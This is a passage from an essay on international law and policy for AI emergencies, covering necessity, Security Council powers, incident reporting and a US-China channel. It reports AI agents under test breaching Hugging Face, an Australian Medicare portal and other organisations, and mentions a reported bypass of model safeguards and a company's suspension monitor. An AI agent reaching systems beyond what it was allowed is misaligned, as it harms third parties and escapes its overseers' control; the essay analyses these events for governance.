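If the agent copied itself to state C, and C cooperated fully, B could not take countermeasures against C for A's wrongdoing. B would need C's consent or a separate case of necessity to act there. Other countries might want to help B by joining its countermeasures against A. Estonia has supported such collective responses to cyber operations, while France has rejected them. The Commission left the question open in 2001.

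Bombing the data centre would be far harder to justify, because neither excuse permits force. Self-defence permits force only after an armed attack or, in many governments' view, when one is imminent. A cyber operation that caused deaths in hospitals could be serious enough to qualify as an armed attack. But some lawyers think a state can defend itself on foreign soil only if the host state is responsible for the attack. The United States and several allies also accept force against private groups that the host is "unwilling or unable" to stop. Even this theory probably doesn't cover a malfunction, because nobody would have meant to attack anyone.

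### How an oil spill became a rule

In March 1967 the Liberian tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, with about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil on board. Attempts to disperse the oil and refloat the ship failed, and on 28 March British aircraft began bombing the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Liberia had exclusive authority over the ship under the ordinary law of the sea. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), Britain stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else, but offered no legal justification at the time. No government protested, and lawyers have cited the case as an example of necessity ever since.

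In November 1969, governments adopted a convention that lets a coastal state take necessary measures on the high seas when a shipping accident creates a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution to its coast. Before acting, the coastal state must consult the ship's flag state and notify owners whose interests it knows the measures would harm. It may consult independent experts from a list agreed in advance. In extreme urgency, it can act first and report afterwards. Its measures must be proportionate, and it must pay compensation for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary.

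Such an agreement is considerably better than relying on a legal excuse. A coastal state doesn't have to prove that bombing the wreck was the only option, or argue about whether it helped to cause the spill. Shipowners know beforehand what may happen to a wreck, and governments know whom to contact. A similar AI agreement could let an injured state disrupt a specified system after making an urgent request to the host state. The injured state would have to preserve evidence and pay for excessive damage.

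The comparison is limited in an important way, because the high seas belong to nobody, whereas a data centre stands on some country's territory. The 1969 convention doesn't let Britain enter a French port to deal with a French tanker, and it exempts warships and other state-owned ships on government service. Governments would probably demand a similar exemption for military AI. They would also worry that a power to shut down a foreign system could be used as cover for sabotage or espionage, which was hardly a concern with a leaking tanker.

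The timing is also discouraging, because governments took 32 months after the accident to agree on the convention, and it entered into force only in 1975. Still, the convention shows that governments can turn one country's improvised response into a power with limits, even when the legal basis for the original act was uncertain. It is better evidence for a narrow new treaty than for the view that existing tools are enough.

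### What the Security Council could order

The Security Council doesn't need any of these excuses. Before it can use its binding powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must decide under Article 39 that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then lets it order measures short of force, such as cutting "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The Council could therefore require every state to block a dangerous AI service, freeze the operator's money and stop selling the operator chips. If it considered such measures inadequate, it could authorise force under Article 42. Its decisions take priority over a state's other treaty obligations.

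The Security Council could probably also order a host state to shut down a system or admit inspectors. Chapter VII of the UN Charter doesn't mention AI, but the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, and the Council has imposed intrusive inspections before, most notably in Iraq after the Gulf War. The host would still have to make the company obey, and an order would not help if neither the host nor anyone else could still control the system.

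Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 is the closest precedent for action before a disaster. It requires all states to prohibit terrorists and other private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control related materials. No treaty that states had signed contained this full set of duties. The Council imposed them by a unanimous vote, partly out of concern about illicit nuclear trade, and created a committee to review national reports. The resolution applies whatever tools a group uses to make a weapon, so governments must already prohibit private groups from developing biological weapons with AI's help.

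The Council could copy this design for AI by requiring each state to secure powerful models against theft and to give a national office the power to halt them. That would supply the domestic powers missing in Truby's playbook without years of treaty negotiations. But resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" controls and largely lets governments decide what those are. Some countries also objected that the Council's 15 members should not legislate for everyone else, and they would surely object again if the permanent members wrote rules for an industry that a few of them dominate.

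The Security Council can interpret a threat to the peace broadly. In September 2014, in Resolution 2177, it declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security, although nobody had started the outbreak on purpose. More than 130 countries sponsored the resolution. By the same reasoning, an AI malfunction that caused comparable suffering could qualify without the Council first having to find a culprit.

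The precedent is less impressive as an emergency measure. The resolution came 41 days after the WHO declared its own emergency, and it appealed to states rather than ordering them. It urged them to lift general travel restrictions, but the entry bans that Rhymer and Speare counted were still in place about six months later. The Council's attention was clearly not enough by itself to end the bans, though a binding order might have worked.

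A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. A permanent member can vote on Chapter VII measures even when they concern its own territory. The two countries most likely to host an uncontrolled advanced model, the United States and China, could therefore block an order against themselves. Either could also abstain and let the order pass, and a government that had lost control of a model might well want the help.

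Disagreement can delay the Council even without a veto. It adopted its first resolution on COVID-19 on 1 July 2020, five months after the WHO declared an international emergency, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the WHO. An AI emergency might be over, or beyond control, long before diplomats resolved such a dispute. The Council's powers are therefore most credible against a smaller state that harbours a dangerous system, or when the great powers all fear the same threat.

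### What the Council has said about AI

The Council held its first meeting on AI's risks in July 2023. China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned governments against using it to censor or repress people, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. After the next debate, in December 2024, the Geneva Graduate Institute found that most members wanted a framework based on international law but disagreed on its terms. Russia considered the Council the wrong forum for governing military AI.

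Much of the early discussion was about warfare. At an open debate in September 2025, Secretary-General Guterres called for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*). In December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement recalling the Security Council's responsibility for peace and security. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, notes that the statement took no position on how to govern AI, and interprets its careful wording as a sign of how divided states are over whether the Council should have a role.

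On 23 September 2026, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That would bring AI within the Council's remit. AI agents had already breached foreign computer systems before the meeting, so members had real cases to consider.

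Several speakers asked for parts of an emergency system. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for fast reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and experts. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

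The American representative, Michael Kratsios, favored the Council and similar bodies sharing best practices for building national capacity, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, Xinhua, 2026) reports that Russia also said states should decide on controls nationally, and that it wanted any dialogue to be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Neither position excludes an emergency order against a particular system. But if the Council tried to impose general AI duties like those in resolution 1540, it would probably face at least one veto.

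The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that the Security Council lacks regular access to technical expertise and has not worked out when AI creates a threat to the peace under Article 39. It recommends regular briefings and better use of existing expert groups, which seems realistic, because the permanent members would not agree on a dedicated body. The Council could also agree informally on the kinds of AI event that would justify an urgent meeting. No permanent member would have to give up its veto, and diplomats would have less need to argue during a crisis about whether to meet.

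### Law that looks for a culprit or an excuse

*Aware but Unwired* also observes that the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct, while AI often obscures both. In *International Law for a Fragile World* (2026), Sergey Sayapin, a law professor at KIMEP University in Kazakhstan, makes the same objection to international law as a whole. He argues that the law is built around actors whose decisions can be traced, but technological harm increasingly comes from interactions between code, data and infrastructure. His examples include flash crashes, in which trading algorithms have disrupted markets within minutes without malice or central direction. In an earlier post, he wrote that legal responsibility assumes fairly linear chains of cause and effect.

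The example of states A and B partly answers his objection. B could rely on necessity without knowing who directed the agent, or whether anyone did. Due diligence requires B to identify a state with power over the data centre, which is easier than finding out who was behind the agent. The climate opinion suggests that courts can also handle cases with many contributors. His objection is much more persuasive for an agent scattered across thousands of hijacked computers, because B would face dozens of host states, most of them unaware of what was happening and each able to stop only a fraction of it.

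Sayapin wants to turn due diligence into a continuous duty to anticipate danger, with compulsory risk assessments for high-impact AI and shared international oversight. The 2001 prevention articles already call for prior assessments and contingency plans, and the Pulp Mills judgment made assessment a general duty for some industrial projects. His proposals for shared oversight and for restricting certain technologies without each state's consent, however, go well beyond present law. Maroz, in *Principles of Responsible State Behavior*, also thinks existing rules may not fully cover AI's risks to peace, and supports a UN treaty on the safe and responsible use of AI.

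Rhys Carvosso criticizes how international law treats disasters in general. His 2020 essay *Techniques for Regulating Disasters across the Breadth of International Law*, which he developed into a 2021 article, identifies two ways the law reconciles a disaster with a state's existing obligations. One is disapplication, where an obligation stops applying. Article 34 of the ITU constitution works somewhat like this, since a state that cuts off dangerous traffic breaches no obligation. The other is exculpation, where the state breaches an obligation but has an excuse such as necessity. Carvosso argues that the use of both techniques depends on outdated sociological ideas about disasters.

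That criticism applies well to AI. Excuses make most sense for sudden external events, such as earthquakes, whereas an AI failure usually follows years of choices by companies and regulators. Excuses also do little for the patients in B's hospitals. Necessity might excuse B for shutting down a server. If A could not stop the agent, it might plead force majeure, which covers events that make compliance materially impossible. Neither plea would oblige anyone to keep engineers on call. Due diligence and the prevention articles do better, because under them the host state should prepare and warn. But no general rule clearly obliges another state with better engineers to lend them to B.

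## What the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 showed

None of the best-known AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 met the full definition of an AI emergency. Several times in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached other organisations' computer systems, including an Australian government portal. The agents seem to have done little lasting damage, and the organisations affected could cope. Starting in December 2025, the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children. This harmed people in many countries, but it didn't exceed any country's capacity to respond.

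The cases still show how soon officials learned of an event and what they could make a company do about it. They are less useful for predicting how governments would behave under pressure, since officials would presumably respond faster to reports of patients dying than to reports of a breached statistics portal.

### Agents that left their tests

Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data, detected an intrusion into its systems in July 2026 and contained it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Nearly 700 agents had taken part.

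Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI understood what its own agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's technical account of 26 August, that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity went beyond what the company had reported (The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*).

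One company notified the public and the police, and the other then notified the public. Both companies are American, so the intrusion gave no government an obvious reason to warn another. No government declared an emergency or needed to. Hugging Face handled containment and recovery itself, replacing the affected credentials, tightening its controls and bringing in outside forensic specialists.

OpenAI has since added an automated monitor to prevent a repeat. It raises an alarm when an agent behaves suspiciously, and the model is suspended unless staff check the alarm within 30 minutes, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI извинилась за взлом сайтов правительства Австралии* (2026). If this works as described, it is much faster than any response governments have agreed among themselves. But it depends on the monitor recognising bad behaviour, and the company had overlooked the earlier signs.

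Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had compromised three organisations during misconfigured tests. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* notes that Anthropic didn't name them. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and the earliest test to April, so three months or more may have passed before the public heard anything. Since the organisations are anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether the breaches crossed a border, when the victims learned of them, or whether any government was involved in the response. The case is therefore nearly useless as evidence about most stages of an emergency response, which is a fair criticism of leaving disclosure to companies.

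All these events happened during testing, before the systems reached customers, so a law that applies only after a company releases a model would not have covered any of them.

### Eighty-four days before Australia heard

The intrusion in Australia is the best test of notification because it crossed a border and left a detailed record. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), the agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

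In November the minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes their contents, and Newsit's *AI εκτός ελέγχου* (2026) adds some dates from inside the government.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing past tests | 54 |
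| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 89 |
| 17 September | The minister for government services learns of it | 91 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |
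| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York | 97 |

The Australian Prime Minister's office did not hear of the incident for 93 days. OpenAI itself did not know for more than half of that time, then knew for another 30 days without disclosing it. It attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company needs time to be sure, but OpenAI could have sent a preliminary warning first, as the Health Regulations encourage states to do when they know too little for a formal notice.

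OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 am to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours, until the agency's daily check of the inbox. Albanese objected to the way OpenAI reported the intrusion as well as to the delay. OpenAI had better channels. Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, had met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The company knew about the intrusion by then, though it isn't clear whether Altman did.

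The treaties discussed so far would not have fixed this, because their contact points connect governments to one another or to an international body. Australia needed an office that a foreign company could reach at any hour, and the company needed a reason to use it. Creating such an office requires no treaty. This is probably the episode's clearest support for Truby's claim that much of the necessary work is practical.

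The remaining nine days passed inside the Australian government. The email described a "security vulnerability" and reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, so the staff who read it had some reason to treat it as routine. But it also said plainly that an OpenAI model was responsible, which should have interested the AI Safety Institute at once. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* names the general Crisis Management Framework as part of the government's preparation for AI incidents, but the framework can't help until someone recognises that it applies to a message. Gomez and colleagues would require a developer's loss of control to be reported immediately, whatever the damage. A similar instruction to the people checking the inbox might have saved most of those nine days.

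Once ministers knew, they quickly set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate, and the minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles considered the impact relatively minor. Press accounts differ on whether the agent's visits to three other public bodies' websites were also breaches. Marles said the agent obtained only public information from them.

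### No claim and no crime

Australia doesn't appear to have made any claim against the United States under international law. Albanese complained to Altman and then raised the incident at the UN General Assembly as a reason to set standards for AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Nobody has suggested that the American government directed the agent or knew what it was doing, so Australia could not attribute the agent's actions to the United States and would find it hard to invoke due diligence. The damage was probably too slight for either argument to matter. Australia also had little reason to quarrel with an ally when OpenAI had apologised and offered money for cyber defence.

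There is also no public sign that anyone used a treaty contact point. The cybercrime network was the obvious candidate, since both countries belong to the Budapest Convention, but it carries requests from investigators and there was no investigation. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened one because nobody had formally reported a crime. Police forces don't always announce their requests, so some contact in the Hugging Face case may have gone unpublished.

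On 10 November the government published the outcome of its rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations. HeadTopics reported that the agent had reached the files without breaking any current Australian law. No court has tested that conclusion. Some experts had wanted a prosecution, including Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who said that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company". Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, was more doubtful. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, he said that a prosecutor would find it very difficult to prove the company's intent or knowledge when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

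American law has a similar gap. The federal computer-crime statute requires intent, and Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that no court has considered how to establish intent when an AI program causes the intrusion. On 5 August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the statute over AI agents made by the AI company Perplexity, but those agents were acting for human users. The incidents suggest that the intent requirement, which the cybercrime conventions share, is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one, because an agent's intrusion can go without a criminal investigation, which leaves the police network with nothing to act on.

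The Australian review proposes an offence of failing to prevent harm. A developer could be guilty if its model did something harmful and it had not taken reasonable measures to prevent this, so a prosecutor would no longer need to find anyone who meant to break in. Ministers have agreed only to consider the offence, but they have promised a new regulator with power to penalise companies and evaluate models independently. Companies may have to report incidents promptly, keep safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use, and allow outside assessments, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

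The reporting deadline is not yet settled, though Kommersant mentions 72 hours as a possibility. Companies that report in time should receive some protection from penalties, which seems essential. OpenAI found this intrusion in its own records and emailed a government that had noticed nothing. If that email could have led to a criminal charge, OpenAI's lawyers might well have advised it to spend longer validating the finding first. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome compulsory reporting. A common rule would at least keep companies that disclose incidents from looking worse than those that don't.

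So far, the evidence collected by the parliamentary inquiry has been more useful than any findings. Parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). By then OpenAI had known about the intrusion for nine days, and it did not tell the government for another three weeks.

### A directive with worldwide effect

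Australia could complain to OpenAI, but the United States had already shown that it could order an American developer to restrict access to its models. In June 2026 the US government became concerned about a reported way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and directed the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes.

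Nothing in the emergency treaties matches the government's directive for speed and reach, and it needed no agreement from the countries where people were using the models. Someone who thinks existing tools are enough could fairly count it as one of them. It was also a working example of what Truby's playbook calls for, a way to slow or stop high-risk AI services.

The restriction was crude, however. The government aimed it at foreign users, but it also stopped domestic ones because the company could not separate them. In an actual emergency, an order might need to keep a model running for hospitals while cutting off everyone else, which would also require identity checks that Anthropic evidently lacked. Biometric Update adds that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could have it reviewed. Foreign users had even less opportunity than Americans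 to challenge the decision, although a sudden 18-day outage could cause serious trouble in a country whose banks or hospitals depended on a model.

The directive also worked only because Anthropic still controlled the models and was willing to obey. After the Hugging Face intrusion, American lawmakers from both parties proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or throttle dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). They seem to think that present powers are insufficient even against a cooperative company. A power designed for this purpose could include conditions and a right of appeal, which would be better than adapting a rule about foreigners.

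### Grok and the limits of national orders

The Grok case involved orders from many governments at the same time. In December 2025, users found that the chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit uploaded photographs to undress the people in them. It was soon producing thousands of such images an hour. Because the images were public, detecting the problem and notifying governments were hardly an issue, and governments only had to make the company stop.

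They went about it separately. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) lists the responses:

- Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok.
- Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation.
- French police raided the Paris offices of X, the social network on which Grok runs.
- India demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to act.
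- The European Commission ordered X to preserve internal documents.
- California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

xAI then blocked the images in places where they were illegal, and users elsewhere could go on making them. The national orders therefore had some effect, but only inside each country's borders.

The Just Security article proposes a standing network of AI safety institutes, including China's, that would exchange data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours. Governments would also sign notification agreements requiring each to respond to a foreign regulator's alarm as far as its own law allowed, with a minimum response that every signatory could manage. These agreements would need no new treaty body, and according to the article, governments could activate them within months.

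This would be useful in a case like the Australian one, where the main problem was that nobody knew. It is less clear that it would have stopped Grok, because every government already had the information, and an obligation limited by domestic law would have let permissive countries do very little. Just Security argues that nobody could have stopped the images without multilateral coordination. But the directive to Anthropic six months later shows that a single government can take a model offline everywhere if it has authority over the developer and wants to use it. In the Grok case, the American response came from a state attorney general and senators who wrote to Apple and Google. The federal government may have lacked a suitable power over images, since the Anthropic directive concerned security, and free-speech law complicates any order about content. Even so, the contrast suggests that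 political will mattered more than Just Security allows.

### The powers Britain lacked

Most countries are closer to Australia's position than to America's, because they use models made by foreign companies. A 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, examined what Britain could do in that position and found that the government lacked the emergency powers to respond to a disaster involving AI, such as the disruption of critical infrastructure or a terrorist attack. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers might be left "scrambling to find levers" and then discover that the levers weren't attached to anything. He doubted that laws written 20 or 50 years ago for other purposes were the best basis for action needed within hours.

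The report makes 34 proposals. Officials could compel technology companies to share information and could restrict public access to their models in an emergency. Companies would have to report serious security incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises. Shaffer Shane presents this as an alternative to regulating the models themselves. The approach is to accept that more dangerous models will be more widely available than one would like, and to prepare for the consequences.

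That is close to Truby's approach, but at least for Britain, it contradicts his claim that governments already have the legal tools. A British order could require a foreign company to cut off users in Britain, and a company with British staff and customers would probably obey. But the order could not by itself make an American developer switch off a model that was attacking Britain from a server in Texas.

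The think tank hoped its proposals would go into the government's long-delayed AI bill. A year later, the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced models. The week after, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Ministers could have improved their plans without legislation, but they would normally need an act of Parliament to gain the power to compel companies.

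### Reporting, inspection or national law

The long delay before Australia learned of the intrusion is usually treated as an argument for compulsory reporting. It is a good argument, but a reporting duty would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovering the intrusion, Australia would have known by 14 August, 57 days after it happened instead of 84. No reporting duty could have shortened the first 54 days, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. If the agent had still been active and doing serious damage, those 54 days would have mattered far more than the rest.

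Supporters of inspection can point to those 54 days, and to how much outsiders depend on what companies choose to reveal. OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face intrusion, and they produced a 91-page analysis. But the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An inspector with legal powers could have chosen the dates. The activity that Wiedermann-Moeller found in May fell outside that period, and OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

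It is less certain that an inspector would have found the Australian intrusion any sooner. OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", more than any visiting team could read. Inspectors would do better to test the company's own monitoring, for example by checking that staff really review alarms within 30 minutes. Better detection does not always require access to the developer. Hugging Face caught the July attack from its own side, and Wiedermann-Moeller was working from outside OpenAI. Stronger monitoring at hospitals, banks and government agencies would also help against human attackers, and governments can pay for it without anyone's permission.

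The Anthropic directive is the best evidence that national law matters more than either of these, since it is the only case in which a government stopped a model worldwide. That seems right for containment, because neither a report to the Australian government nor an inspector's finding would have stopped a model unless the US government or the company had acted on it. But very few governments have this power, and they may not use it for another country's benefit. The US government acted in June over its own security concern. Nobody yet knows whether it would suspend a profitable American model for 18 days because Australia asked.

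Countries without leading developers therefore still need help from the governments of countries that have them. They can probably most realistically ask those governments to make their companies report incidents and then to pass on urgent warnings. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the planned incident channel between the United States and China would first need such domestic reporting rules, and that an agent's unauthorised access to foreign systems would probably trigger its use. The intrusion in Australia would have met that condition on the first day, but the American government could have passed on a warning only after OpenAI had noticed the intrusion.

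## Who would declare an AI emergency, and whether governments can agree in advance

No international official can declare an AI emergency today, even if a model is spreading through foreign networks or a failure has frozen a region's payments. The head of the WHO could declare a health emergency over an outbreak that AI had helped to cause, and any government can declare an emergency at home. Supporters of the existing-tools view would close this gap by agreement, assuming that governments can agree on what counts as an emergency and who declares it more easily than they can found an institution. The evidence for that assumption is limited so far. UN members declined an emergency procedure that required no new institution, and the United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents without defining an incident.

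### The procedure that UN members declined

In March 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to let whoever held his office convene an "emergency platform" when a complex shock hit much of the world at once. His policy brief described the platform as a set of protocols rather than a permanent body. The Secretary-General would decide when a crisis was severe and widespread enough to convene it, after consulting the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, the affected countries and regional organisations. The platform would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and anyone else who could help, for a limited period that the Secretary-General could extend.

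Guterres's examples of such shocks included large-scale disruptive activity in cyberspace, a breakdown in global digital connections, and unforeseen events. A severe AI emergency could have fallen under any of these, and officials would not have had to establish its cause first. The platform closely resembles the global co-ordinator that Truby proposed almost three years later, except that Guterres said who would hold the power.

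States would not grant the Secretary-General the proposed standing authority. In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, they dropped the proposal's name, defined complex global shocks and affirmed his role in convening governments during a crisis. But they asked him only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response "within existing authorities" and in consultation with them. Their definition of a shock would also exclude most AI emergencies, because it requires severe effects on a significant proportion of the world's countries and people. The definition would not cover an AI agent disabling every hospital in one small country.

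Many developing countries and Russia were uneasy about letting one official decide that a crisis was global, and feared that such a decision would threaten their sovereignty. Russia alone probably could not have stopped the platform. On the day of adoption, it proposed an amendment against UN intervention in domestic affairs, and 143 states voted to set the amendment aside, with seven opposed. A majority of that size could have kept the platform if its members had cared enough about it.

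The Secretary-General can still act without new authority. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, he may bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace, and an uncontrolled AI system could be one. Guterres used the article in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. The Council met two days later, and the United States vetoed the draft resolution. Article 99 can therefore bring diplomats together quickly, which is much of what Truby wants from a co-ordinator, but it can't force a decision.

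On AI itself, states have since focused on creating bodies to study and discuss the technology. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and early in 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

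This sequence is a problem for the view that existing tools are enough. Within a year of declining a procedure, states founded a new institution, the panel, which was easier for them to accept because it cannot declare an emergency or summon anyone. Governments seem to care more about how much power a proposal confers than about whether it creates a new body. Even with these limits, the United States, which has the largest AI companies, would not accept the panel.

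### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China avoided these arguments by dealing only with each other. After their September 2026 summit, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", along with a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House described the outcome similarly, but called the technology "super intelligence" and said both leaders would use that name, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but continued to use "AI".

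The difference between the two names could matter, because an official who wanted to avoid giving a warning could say that the faulty model was not superintelligent. A commentary in The Jakarta Post suggests that the loose term suits both governments because they can discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control without committing to technical definitions. That is a reasonable way to start talks, but a poor basis for deciding quickly whether to warn the other government.

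Neither government has said publicly what would count as an incident. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American proposal covered AI incidents with national security implications (Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). The White House announcement gave no date for the channel to open, and the Greek technology site InfoCom notes that it did not specify what information each side would share. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify, and who would sit at each end of the line.

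Specialists who support the channel disagree widely about the threshold for using it. Triolo would use it whenever an agent gained unauthorised access to systems in the other country, even if it did no damage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the governments would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but it would also require each government to admit to many embarrassing failures that had hurt nobody, and officials might well stop reporting after a few months. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would add a separate rule that both leaders should be told quickly about any incident involving the systems that control nuclear weapons.

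A simple compromise would be to use two thresholds. Technical staff could routinely exchange notices about intrusions, while governments reserved the political line for events that had caused serious harm or looked likely to. This would also give the staff practice before they had to report a serious event, such as one affecting a hospital.

The channel also depends on how soon companies must report incidents to their own governments. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and other network operators four hours. California's SB 53 generally gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to report one that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. American officials could therefore have a working hotline but not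 learn of an incident for two weeks.

A government that receives a prompt warning may not believe it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking on purpose. Suspicion is already high, and Bessent has alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models played a part in cyberattacks. If a Chinese official called to say that an agent had escaped, American officials might suspect that the caller was preparing an excuse. The call would be more convincing if it came with technical records that the other side could check, such as the addresses the agent was using, in a format that engineers had agreed on beforehand.

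### What the November talks produced

Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and that in the next round of talks they would also discuss how to test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

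The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that nobody should launch a major military operation without a person involved. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the new commitment. It would also do little in most AI emergencies, because they would begin with a system belonging to a company or a criminal.

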